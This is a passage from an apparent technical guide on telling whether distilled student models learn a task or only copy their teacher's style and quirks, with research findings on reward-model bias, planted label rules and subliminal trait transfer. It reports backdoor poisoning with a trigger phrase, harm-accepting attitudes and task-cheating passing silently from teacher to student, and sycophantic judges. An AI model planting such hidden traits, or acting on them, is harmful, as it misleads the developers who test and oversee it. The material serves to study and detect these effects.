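| B: "Wonderful, it broke on the second day" | Negative | Negative | Positive |
| C: "It still works after a year" | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| D: "It broke on the second day" | Negative | Negative | Negative |

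The two students agree on A and D, which are also the most common kinds of review. They differ on B and C, which a random test set may hardly contain. Let the letters stand for the probability of "positive" that a student gives to each version. Then

content effect = ½ × [(*A* − *B*) + (*C* − *D*)]

style effect = ½ × [(*A* − *C*) + (*B* − *D*)].

The student that learned the task has a content effect of 1 and a style effect of 0, and the student that learned the style has the reverse. Real students probably fall in between. A student that understands plain statements but takes sarcastic praise literally would get A, C and D right and B wrong, so both effects would be ½.

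The developer should average the effects over many reviews and also measure them in the teacher and in a control student, since a habit the control shares probably did not come from this teacher. The person who designs the edits must also decide the correct labels, because the teacher would probably label B positive, and a student that had learned the style would then look correct.

As Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, a contrast set can reveal a fault but cannot prove that there is none, because nobody can write every relevant variation. For example, a student may pass a test for reliance on praise words and still rely on exclamation marks.

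### Style and substance in reward models

Paired edits are well suited to testing reward models, which choose between answers that may differ in both quality and style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) has 1,327 prompts, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both. It also rewrote each answer to give a short version, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

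The benchmark groups these comparisons by style. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in "Easy" comparisons, the styles match in "Normal" ones, and the incorrect answer is more elaborate in "Hard" ones. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a reward model that judges content should do well on all three, whereas one that relies on length or formatting will do well on Easy and badly on Hard.

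The model with the best overall score in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. In one example, about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct explanation and 4.47 to a copy that replaced "superposition" with the wrong term, "entanglement". When the wrong version also had a longer ending, its score rose to 4.66. SOLAR-10.7B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard, so a high Hard score alone can reflect a preference for plain answers.

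In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) asked whether such preferences match people's. They had GPT-4o edit answers to add one of five features: extra length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user (sycophancy), or vagueness. They made 100 pairs for each feature, and three people judged each pair. The researchers then compared the majority view with the choices of four reward models, all trained on the same preference data.

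Overall, the reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs. The size and meaning of the bias varied by feature:

- They preferred answers with list formatting 89.5% of the time, but so did people, and the disagreement was only about 13%.
- They preferred longer answers 60.1% of the time, more often than people did.
- Disagreement exceeded 50% for both jargon and vagueness, which the models favoured much more than people did.
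- On sycophancy the disagreement was about 41%, although the reward models chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people.

Three commercial models acting as judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The training data partly explain the reward models' preferences. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer used lists, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have strengthened some of these modest tendencies. On the edited pairs, the five features had an average correlation of 0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

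### Trying to repair the bias

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the biases. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on the edited pairs. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general benchmark barely changed.

Most of this gain came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. It fell by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose by 4.7 for lists and 3.8 for sycophancy. The models had not favoured the edited answers more than people did on lists and sycophancy before the extra training, so the training overcorrected. With 100 pairs per feature, the smaller changes could also be due to chance.

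Later work has found similar problems with corrections. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can shift training pressure onto others. It cites two remedies for length bias that lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a length correction raised the correlation between reward and length from 0.37 to 0.44 for one Llama-based reward model on a new benchmark. A developer who removes one habit from a student should therefore repeat the tests for the others, and include items where the suspected feature improves the answer.

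### When the editor has a style of its own

If a model makes the edits, it may change more than the developer asked. A request to lengthen an answer may also make it more formal, and the student may react to the formality. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced this problem by having GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice, first adding the feature and then removing it, and comparing the two rewrites. GPT-4o had therefore edited both versions, but if it tends to add something else along with jargon, for example, they could still differ in that too.

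Edits can also change the right answer by accident. *DynaCF* (2026) discards edited answers that share too few words with the original, and sets stricter limits for mathematics and code, where a small change can make a correct answer wrong. But this check is crude, because adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning while keeping almost all of its words.

Paraphrasing may also leave the cue intact. Xu and Gao had DeepSeek V4 Pro reword the faulty steps in 285 runs. In a sample of 60, people judged that 56 kept their meaning exactly and four differed slightly. But the simple word-based classifier still found the faulty step in 273 of the 285 runs, so the rewording had removed little of the cue. A student whose score does not fall after paraphrasing may be using the content or a cue that the paraphraser preserved.

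Gardner and colleagues preferred to have experts edit the inputs without seeing any model's answers, because edits made in response to one model's failures may reflect that model's peculiarities. Expert editing is affordable for a few hundred short reviews. If a developer uses a model to make the edits instead, it should come from a different family than the teacher. It should also produce a control set by rewriting every review without changing the feature being tested. If the student's answers change on the control set too, the rewriting itself is affecting them.

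Another option is to find examples that nobody has edited. *BiasReducer* (2026) collected 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers in which people preferred the shorter answer, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. However, the answers in each pair can differ in many ways besides style. Also, a reward model that always chose the shorter answer would get a perfect score. To rule that out, a developer would need to add pairs in which people preferred the longer answer.

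## Planting a known quirk in the labels

The tests so far depend on someone noticing or guessing the teacher's habits. A developer can avoid this by deliberately adding a mistake to the labels. The developer then knows which labels are wrong and what rule they follow, and can measure how readily this student learns such a rule with this training recipe.

### A rule about delivery

Suppose the teacher has labelled 20,000 training reviews, of which 1,000 (5%) mention delivery, and 400 of those 1,000 are labelled negative. The developer changes these 400 labels, so that every review mentioning delivery is now "positive", and trains a student on the result. A second student trains on the original labels with 400 negatives, picked at random from the whole set, changed to positive. A third trains on the teacher's original labels, which are "clean" only in that they lack the planted rule. If the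 recipe chooses checkpoints by validation score, the developer should alter the validation labels in the same way, because a teacher's real habits would affect those labels too.

The developer then collects 400 new reviews that mention delivery and that the teacher labels negative, and counts how many each student calls positive. The results might look like this:

| Training labels | Delivery complaints called "positive" | Accuracy on other reviews |
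|---|---|---|
| Delivery rule | 70% | 83% |
| Random flips | 9% | 83% |
| Clean | 8% | 83% |

The random-flip student is the best baseline, because its training set has as many altered labels and as many positive ones as the set with the delivery rule. The *uptake* of the rule is the share of the possible increase that occurred:

uptake = (0.70 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09) ≈ 67%.

The developer can measure uptake without independent labels because they wrote the rule. Accuracy on other reviews does require independent labels, but is worth checking because the student may have become more favourable in general, or may have extended the rule to reviews that mention "shipping" or "the courier".

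If the developer also applies the delivery rule to the held-out labels, the rule changes 2% of them. The first student matches 70% of the changed labels and the second matches 9%, which raises the first student's held-out agreement by about 1.2 percentage points relative to the second's.

A large difference between the first two students would fit the results of Burns and colleagues, whose students copied patterned errors more than random flips. In *Label noise in segmentation networks*, Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021) found a similar contrast when they added errors to outlines of brain tumours on scans. Models trained on these outlines performed fairly well when the errors were unbiased but not when they were biased.

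### Varying the dose

The developer should repeat the experiment with fewer altered labels, to see how often a habit must occur before the student learns it. It is better to do this by removing some of the delivery reviews, and keeping the rule consistent on those that remain, than by restoring the correct label on 300 of the 400 complaints. If those labels were restored, most complaints about delivery would be labelled negative again, and training would favour ignoring the altered labels that were left.

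The number of altered examples can matter more than their share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models from scratch on text that included documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). With 250 such documents, models of every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters learned to write gibberish after the phrase, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100, none did. The number of altered examples was also the main factor when they fine-tuned an existing model. A developer who tests 400 altered labels among 20,000 should therefore not assume that the same 400 would be harmless among 200,000.

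Adding clean data can even make a quirk spread. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits. They added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The other digits had correct labels and no patch. When they then put the patch on 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, the network classified only 9.8% of them as "7". After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set, the figure rose to 60.5%.

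A likely reason is that the first training set did not show whether the label "7" went with the patch or with the digits 0 to 4. The added images showed that it went with the patch. The network learned to label patched images of 0 to 4 as "7" with or without the added images, so the clean data changed only which other images it labelled "7". A developer should therefore plant the quirk in the full training mixture rather than test a suspicious batch of labels by itself.

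### Control tasks

Researchers who study the insides of language models have used arbitrary labels for a related purpose. They often train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's activations. A probe may score well because the activations contain the property in a usable form, or only because the probe is powerful enough to learn the task itself.

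To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. If "dog" drew "adverb", then every "dog" was an adverb. No knowledge of grammar helps with this *control task*, so a probe can do well only by memorising the words one at a time. Hewitt and Liang defined

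selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a difference (called selectivity) of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The larger probe's score on real parts of speech was much weaker evidence about the activations, because that probe could learn almost any labelling of words. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on real parts of speech by only 0.1 points.

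A developer could do the same with a student by giving each product a random label and training a copy of the student to predict that label from reviews. If the copy scores 90% on new reviews of those products, and the real student agrees with its teacher on 92%, that agreement is little evidence that the teacher's labels follow the task, because the student would have learned almost any regular labelling.

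Low selectivity can mislead, though. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a prompted language model scored 74.48% on randomly assigned part-of-speech labels, which made it look like the least selective method in the comparison. The paper's other tests suggested otherwise. It therefore questions whether success on random labels comes only from the probe, since the activations may also make such labels easier to learn. Large students can probably fit arbitrary labels too, but that does not prove that they learned the real task in an arbitrary way.

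Controls are more informative when they imitate a particular shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Success depends partly on where in the reasoning the state comes from, so one control shuffles the real labels among states from the same position. All 50 main probes did better than this control, so they had learned more than position. A developer who suspects a student relies on product names could likewise shuffle the labels among reviews of the same product. A student that does no better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones has probably learned little beyond each product's reputation.

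### Traits that do not appear in the labels

A careful reader could find the delivery rule in the labels, but a student can also pick up a trait from labels that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it *subliminal learning*. In the design described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers tell the teacher to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers. They train a student on the rest, without the instruction, and ask it questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

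Many student models trained on the output of a teacher model that favours cats name cats far more often than they did before training. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in an open Qwen model they found it for only four animals. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the effect also occurs with program code and written reasoning in place of numbers.

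Blank and colleagues propose that the instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a fairly constant direction, which changes its favourite animal and, incidentally, the numbers it chooses. In their account, a student that starts as a copy of the same model can reproduce those numbers by shifting its own activations in a similar direction, and so also acquires the preference for cats. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference.

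The choice of numbers is thus a kind of label style. In one experiment for *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) made artificial lists by drawing every number at random, with the same frequencies as the first numbers in the teacher's lists. These lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models, where the order of the numbers, or their relation to the prompt, probably mattered more.

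This account could also explain why a shared base model matters, since a different model may represent cats and numbers in unrelated ways. Cloud and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that if teacher and student start from the same weights, then under certain conditions imitating the teacher on any data moves the student towards the teacher. They found no transfer between models that started from different weights.

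However, Tang and colleagues did find some transfer between models that didn't share a base model. They compared students of biased teachers with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. When the Pythia teacher and student shared a base model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control did, and these students' probability of naming it rose by a median of 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had read their training text in a different order, 19% of students exceeded every control, and their median increase over their matched controls was 0.8 points. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but it is usually much weaker without one.

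### The dispute over LoRA

Most of these experiments on open models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to train a large model. LoRA freezes each original table of weights *W*₀ and learns a small addition to it:

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

*B* and *A* are two narrow tables, and *α* scales the addition. The *rank*, *r*, limits how many independent directions the change can have. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change freely.

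In June 2026, Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is a product of this method. In their Qwen experiments, the preference for cats was strongest at rank 8, where 39% of answers named cats, compared with 9.5% before training. It was weak at very low ranks, had vanished by rank 128, and did not appear with full fine-tuning. The effect also depended on the prompt. A student whose teacher preferred wolves named wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same standing instruction as in training ("You are Qwen…"), but in only 12.9% without it.

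Feng, Springer and colleagues challenged the conclusion about rank in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (November 2026). Nief and colleagues had trained every rank with the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. With 25,800 lists of numbers, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student named them 3% of the time. With 500,000 different lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

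Feng and colleagues think the common factor is *regularisation*, meaning any constraint that favours simple changes to the model, such as a low rank. Penalising large weight changes also strengthened the transfer, as did training on more examples, which makes the data harder to memorise. Repeating the same 10,000 lists 40 times did not have the same effect in the higher-rank students.

Tang and colleagues also observed transfer with full fine-tuning, so LoRA is not necessary. But Nief and colleagues were right that full fine-tuning on a modest amount of data transfers little, as the 3% figure confirms. Their finding about prompts also holds, because Feng and colleagues tested students with the same default instruction used in training. Feng and colleagues also chose the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, so their figures show how much can transfer under favourable conditions,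 not how much would transfer in a typical run.

Whether a student picks up a quirk can also depend on its other training data. Clarke and colleagues instructed a teacher model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction, the student answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise.

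They describe this with a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that a student shows is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*_c)).

*n*ₚ is the number of lists from the German-speaking teacher, *n*_c is the number of clean lists, and *q* measures how similar the clean task is to the other task, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent the student's resistance to linking the trait with the task and with the name. With *a* = 50, *c* = 1,500 and *q* = 1, the formula gives 3% without clean lists and 76% with 100,000 of them. Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration, so the near match with 0% and 72% is only modest support for the formula. The formula also does not explain why the trait sometimes transfers without any clean data when there are very many lists from the German-speaking teacher.

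### Attitudes behind correct answers

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) used ordinary training material instead of lists of numbers, and their students did not share the teacher's base model. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks of harm to people and another to avoid them. On ManagerBench, a test in which a model must choose between meeting its business objective and avoiding a stated risk of harm, the first copy avoided harm in 24.9% of cases and the second in 56.3%. The two copies had almost equal general knowledge scores.

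Both copies then answered the same questions on science, engineering and mathematics. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers, and none of the material contained harmful requests or refusals. They trained separate students on each set of answers, with these results for two of the three student models:

| Student model | Teacher's attitude to harm | Accuracy on held-out questions | Harm avoidance |
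|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Accepts it | 57.9% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Avoids it | 56.0% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Accepts it | 64.1% | 28.1% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Avoids it | 64.2% | 51.5% |

The students of the two teachers differed by 28 and 23 points in harm avoidance, nearly as much as the teachers did. A developer who checked only the science questions would have seen almost no difference. Two standard tests of whether models refuse harmful requests showed no consistent pattern, so a routine safety check could also have missed the change.

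The attitude seems to lie partly in small word choices. At about 2% of positions in the answers, the two teachers would have continued the same text differently, often with ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". When Tang and Yen left these positions out of the training loss, the difference in harm avoidance fell from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not consistently reduce it. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the effect. Further training on preferred and rejected answers made students more careful about harm, but those of the harm-accepting teacher remained less careful than those of the original Qwen3-32B.

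Tang and Yen deliberately gave these teachers strong, opposite attitudes, so the experiment does not show how much of its attitude an ordinary teacher passes on. When they repeated it with Mistral teachers, the effect was weaker, and the Granite students hardly differed. Students of the harm-avoiding Qwen teacher also became more cautious when only property was at risk, so part of what they learned may have been general caution.

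Checks on the labelled task alone can therefore miss what a student has learned from its teacher. This matters most for general-purpose students that will also do other work, since a classifier that only outputs "positive" or "negative" has few ways to express an attitude to harm. The developer of a general-purpose student should also compare its behaviour on unrelated tasks with a control student's. The form of the questions matters too. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned their teacher's animal in replies to everyday requests.

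### Easier and harder quirks

Planting a quirk shows only how readily a student learns that particular quirk. The delivery rule depends on one topic, which a student can recognise from a few words. A habit that depends on the writer's tone may be harder to learn. Other habits may be easier because they fit what the student already tends to do. For example, taking sarcastic praise literally conflicts less with what the student has already learned about reviews than labelling "Arrived smashed, avoid" as positive.

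Uptake can vary widely even among quirks that look equally difficult. Blank and colleagues used the same method to try to transfer preferences for 16 animals, and preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not transfer to their Qwen students at all. A preference for peacocks did not appear after two passes through the data but did after ten. But *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of much more complex traits, including better letter counting and a tendency to cheat on tasks, although the results depended heavily on the exact set-up.

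An uptake of 67% for the delivery rule therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much the student learns of the teacher's real habits, and an uptake of zero would not show that it learns none of them. Planting several rules of different kinds gives a better idea of what the student tends to learn, but it still sets no limit for an unidentified habit, because nobody knows how easily the student learns that habit.

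## Free-text labels: wording, correctness and use

Most of the tests so far assume that the student chooses its answer from a short list, so the answer either matches the teacher's label or does not. When the labels are sentences, two good answers rarely match word for word, so the developer has to measure how similar they are. A similarity score rises when the student matches the teacher's wording as well as when it matches the content, which makes copied style even harder to tell from competence.

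Suppose a developer trains a student to summarise reviews in one sentence. One customer likes a watch's battery, but the strap snapped on the second day. A simple measure of similarity to the teacher's summary is word overlap:

overlap = 2 × shared words / (words in one text + words in the other)

| Summary | Overlap with the teacher's | True | Identifies the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher: "The customer is pleased with the battery life but reports that the strap broke" | 100% | Yes | Yes |
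| "The customer is pleased with the battery life but reports that the screen broke" | 93% | No | No |
| "The customer is pleased with the battery life" | 73% | Yes | No |
| "Great battery, though the strap snapped within two days" | 26% | Yes | Yes |

Of the three student summaries, the false one gets the highest overlap and the best one gets the lowest.

A language model judge that compares meanings would probably distinguish a screen from a strap. But it would still compare the student's text with the teacher's, so it would give full marks to a student that repeated the teacher's literal reading of a sarcastic review. The judge may also favour familiar wording, as the experiments on preference leakage found.

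### Three scores instead of one

The remedy is to score resemblance, correctness and usefulness separately. Resemblance is how close the student's text is to the teacher's, which the developer can compute from the teacher's labels alone. To measure correctness, people check each statement in the student's summary against the review, without seeing the teacher's summary. To measure usefulness, the developer gives the student's summary to someone who has not read the review and asks them to do the job the summary is meant for, such as choosing the department that should handle the complaint. The score is how often they choose the same department as someone who has read the review.

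A summary can be correct without being useful, as the third row of the table shows. Less often, a summary is useful despite an error. For example, one that gets the customer's name wrong may still reach the right department.

The developer should also score the teacher's own summaries for correctness and usefulness, because a student can do better than its teacher on these two scores but not on resemblance.

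### Imitations of ChatGPT

An early example of these scores diverging comes from 2023, when several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training their own imitations. The models had up to 13 billion parameters and learned from up to 150 million tokens (words or parts of words), mostly from conversations that users had shared online. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

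Factual tests gave a very different picture. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, on which ChatGPT scored 31%:

| Training on ChatGPT's output | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Broad mix of conversations | 10% | 15% |
| About 6,000 short factual questions and answers | 22% | 27% |

The wording of the broadly trained models came to resemble ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model did the same 13% of the time, and the imitation trained on the most data 81%. ChatGPT itself used a list again 83% of the time when given the same prompt a second time, so the imitation resembled it almost as closely as one could expect. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's. Asked a question about machine learning, one imitation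 followed ChatGPT's layout of an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its explanation was completely wrong.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the imitation models had learned style and not content. Their evidence that the raters missed factual weaknesses is strong, and using GPT-4 as the judge produced the same trends. The fall in factual accuracy is harder to interpret, because Natural Questions counts an answer as right only if it exactly matches a reference answer. A model that has learned to reply in full sentences may be marked wrong even when it states the right fact. For the same reason, part of the gain from training on short factual questions may come from learning to answer in a few words. Even so, that narrower training closed 7 of the 11 percentage points between the larger model and ChatGPT, so imitation can improve measured accuracy. Broad imitation, with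 these amounts of data and the base models of 2023, improved the wording far more than the facts.

### Reasoning traces with wrong answers

Taken alone, a later result on reasoning seems to support the same conclusion. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write 16 traces for each of 3,000 mathematics problems. They split the 48,000 traces into 22,222 with correct final answers and 25,778 with incorrect ones, and trained separate students on each set. On five mathematics benchmarks, the students trained on incorrect traces achieved 97.7% of the accuracy and 94.7% of the gain of those trained on correct traces.

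The students evidently did not memorise the wrong answers. One 4-billion-parameter student solved 13.1% of the training problems before training, 34.6% after training on incorrect traces and 36.4% after training on correct traces. Students also improved without being taught new answers. When Yu and colleagues trained them only on problems that the base models already solved at least seven times out of eight, the gains were similar to those from 3,000 randomly chosen problems.

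Their explanation is that the students mainly learned to organise what they already knew into long, structured reasoning. But the students may have learned more than the form of reasoning, because a trace can end in a wrong answer after a single slip and the rest of it may be sound.

Traces that end in a wrong answer could still consist mostly of correct steps. If every trace has 20 steps, each step is independently right 96% of the time, and any wrong step makes the answer wrong, then 0.96²⁰ ≈ 44% of traces end correctly, close to the 46% in the experiment. The traces that end incorrectly have an average of 0.8/0.56 ≈ 1.4 wrong steps, so about 93% of their steps are right, and a training set of them would contain thousands of valid deductions.

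Real mistakes are probably less evenly spread, and a trace that starts from the wrong method may contain little of value. Yu and colleagues point out that a local error need not invalidate the rest of a trace. Incorrect traces also come more often from harder problems, which may partly make up for their mistakes. A researcher could test whether form alone is enough by grading each step, rather than only the final answer, and training students only on traces in which most steps are wrong.

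The slips may also have done little harm because, like the randomly flipped labels in the earlier experiments, they followed no pattern that a student could learn. A teacher that always used the same invalid method would do more harm, even if some of its final answers happened to be right.

### Facts and skills

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separated content from method by inventing the facts. Each fact was a table that assigned a random digit to every pair of digits, so a model could not work out an entry it had not learned. The student started with 20 tables. It could solve chained problems, in which each step uses the result of the one before, but could hardly solve branching problems, in which several parts are solved separately and then combined. One teacher knew five more tables, and another could also solve branching problems.

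The researchers used *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Across four models, students whose teacher could solve branching problems were right on 79.1% of problems with new branching patterns, compared with 0.7% for a control whose teacher had no extra ability. Students whose teacher knew more tables correctly answered only 13.1% of single questions about the new tables and 0.5% of chains in which every step needed a new table.

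In those chains, the Qwen student kept the teacher's step-by-step format without error but looked up wrong values, such as 0135 instead of 8135. The same method had taught other students to solve new kinds of branching problem, a skill distinct from both wording and factual knowledge. A developer who looked only at the Qwen student's answers might miss this and decide that distillation had passed on only the format.

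The weak transfer of facts also depended on the loss function. Let *p* be the student's probability for a token and *q* the teacher's, and add up over all possible tokens:

reverse loss = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

forward loss = Σ *q* log(*q*/*p*)

The results above come from the reverse loss, which weights each token by the student's probability. Tang and Yang explain that a right answer therefore has little influence if the student almost never generates it. The forward loss becomes very large when the student gives almost no probability to the teacher's answer. Switching to the forward loss raised accuracy on the new tables from 11.0% to 54.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 33.0% to 94.1% for Gemma-2-2B.

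This matters for any student trained on written labels, because the ordinary loss −log *p*(*g*(*x*) | *x*) is a forward loss. Such a student may adopt more of its teacher's facts, right or wrong, than the main result suggests. With the forward loss, a student of the table teacher also made the opposite mistake on a branching problem, recalling every value correctly but combining them in the wrong order. Scoring format, values and order separately would show which the student had learned.

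A test on real questions gave weaker evidence of the same pattern. With the reverse loss, the student's accuracy on 809 questions about recent events fell from 11.3% to 9.6%, although its teacher had learned the answers and scored 84.6%. On 201 competition mathematics problems, another teacher raised the student's accuracy from 17.4% to 23.9%. That is only 13 more problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

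### A habit that came with the traces

A student can also take over its teacher's style while becoming much more accurate. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict the main product of a chemical reaction. The teacher, Kimi K3, wrote 40,000 traces. The researchers counted phrases that suggest backtracking, such as "wait" and "let me reconsider":

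| | Traces with backtracking | Backtracking phrases per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 100% | 11.9 |
| Teacher's traces | 10.6% | 0.23 |
| Student after training | 12.6% | 0.27 |

The student's traces also became much shorter, but the rate per 1,000 tokens shows that length does not explain the change. The student's accuracy rose from 1.2% to 31.0%.

The teacher may reason differently when it works unaided. The researchers had shown it the correct product and asked for concise traces with fixed headings, and either the answer or the instructions could have reduced its backtracking. They did not separate these possible causes or check the phrase count by hand. The list of counted phrases includes ordinary ones such as "rather than", so the count measures wording more reliably than reconsideration. When the researchers asked the trained student to consider alternatives,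 it used the listed phrases about 2.4 times as often but was no more accurate.

The trained student also often gave up correct answers when challenged. When told that its answer was wrong, regardless of whether it was, the student abandoned 31% of its correct answers and corrected only 6% of its wrong ones. When neutrally asked to review its work, it abandoned 6% of its correct answers and corrected 1% of its wrong ones. The study has no comparable student trained on traces with more backtracking, so it cannot show that the inherited style caused this weakness. A test of final answers alone would have missed the weakness, which matters to anyone who wants to discuss a prediction with the model.

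A stronger student, Qwen3.8-27B, learned from the same traces and reached 79.0%, compared with 57.4% for the teacher when it had to predict the products itself. The traces ended with the recorded products rather than the teacher's guesses, so the student had better labels than the teacher could have provided alone. Many of the prompts also left out an important reagent, and the student learned from training what such reactions usually produce in this data set. Its higher score therefore does not quite show a student correcting its teacher's mistakes.

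### Describing features inside a model

Unlike reasoning about mathematics or chemistry, descriptions of a model's internal state do not end in an answer that a program can check, so separating the scores takes more work. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, separated them for descriptions of *features*.

A feature is a direction in the space of a model's activations, defined by a list of numbers as long as one layer's activations. The feature's strength at a given word is the inner product of this list and the layer's activations at that word, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The feature "fires" where its strength is high. If it fires on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a reasonable description is "city names". The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many such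 directions, only a few of which are active at a time.

The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website about the insides of language models. A language model had written a short description of each feature based on passages that made the feature fire. The student was a copy of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the features came from the original Llama 3.1. Li and colleagues inserted a feature's numbers into a question in place of a word, and trained the student to reply with the Neuronpedia description. Unlike the activation readers in the verbalisation study, this student received no original text from which to work out the answer.

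The resemblance test covered 1,550 held-out features. GPT-4.1 mini compared each description with the feature's label and scored it from 0 to 1. The model was prompted to judge whether the description was accurate about when the feature fires, but it saw the label and not the passages, so it could measure only resemblance. In 100 comparisons, it agreed exactly with a human annotator 64% of the time, or 81% with credit for near misses.

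To measure usefulness, they had another model, the *simulator*, read a description and predict how strongly the feature would fire at each word of a passage. The *simulator score* is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths, averaged over passages. A description such as "words" would score badly because it doesn't indicate where in a passage the feature fires.

They also used a copying baseline, which finds the training feature with the largest inner product with each test feature and copies its label word for word. If the trained student had only memorised its training labels and interpolated between them, it should have done about as well.

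| Source of the description | Resemblance to the label (× 100) | Simulator score (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama 3.1 | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Trained Llama 3.1, instruction-following version | 77.1 | 42.7 |
| Trained Qwen3 | 70.3 | 40.6 |
| Copied from the nearest training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Untrained Llama 3.1, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 36.4 |
| The labels themselves | 100 | 43.3 |

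The copied descriptions are real Neuronpedia labels, so they already have the right style. The trained Llama beats them by 17.7 points on resemblance and 11.4 on the simulator score, and this lead must come from something other than style. Adding a baseline that picks a label at random would show how much resemblance comes from wording alone.

The two scores also rank some of the models differently. Copied labels resemble the correct label far more than the untrained model's descriptions do, but they are slightly less useful to the simulator. This reversal is tentative, because taking the best of five attempts may inflate the untrained model's score. The trained models show a similar reversal. The instruction-following version's labels resemble the correct label most closely, but its simulator score is lower than the ordinary version's.

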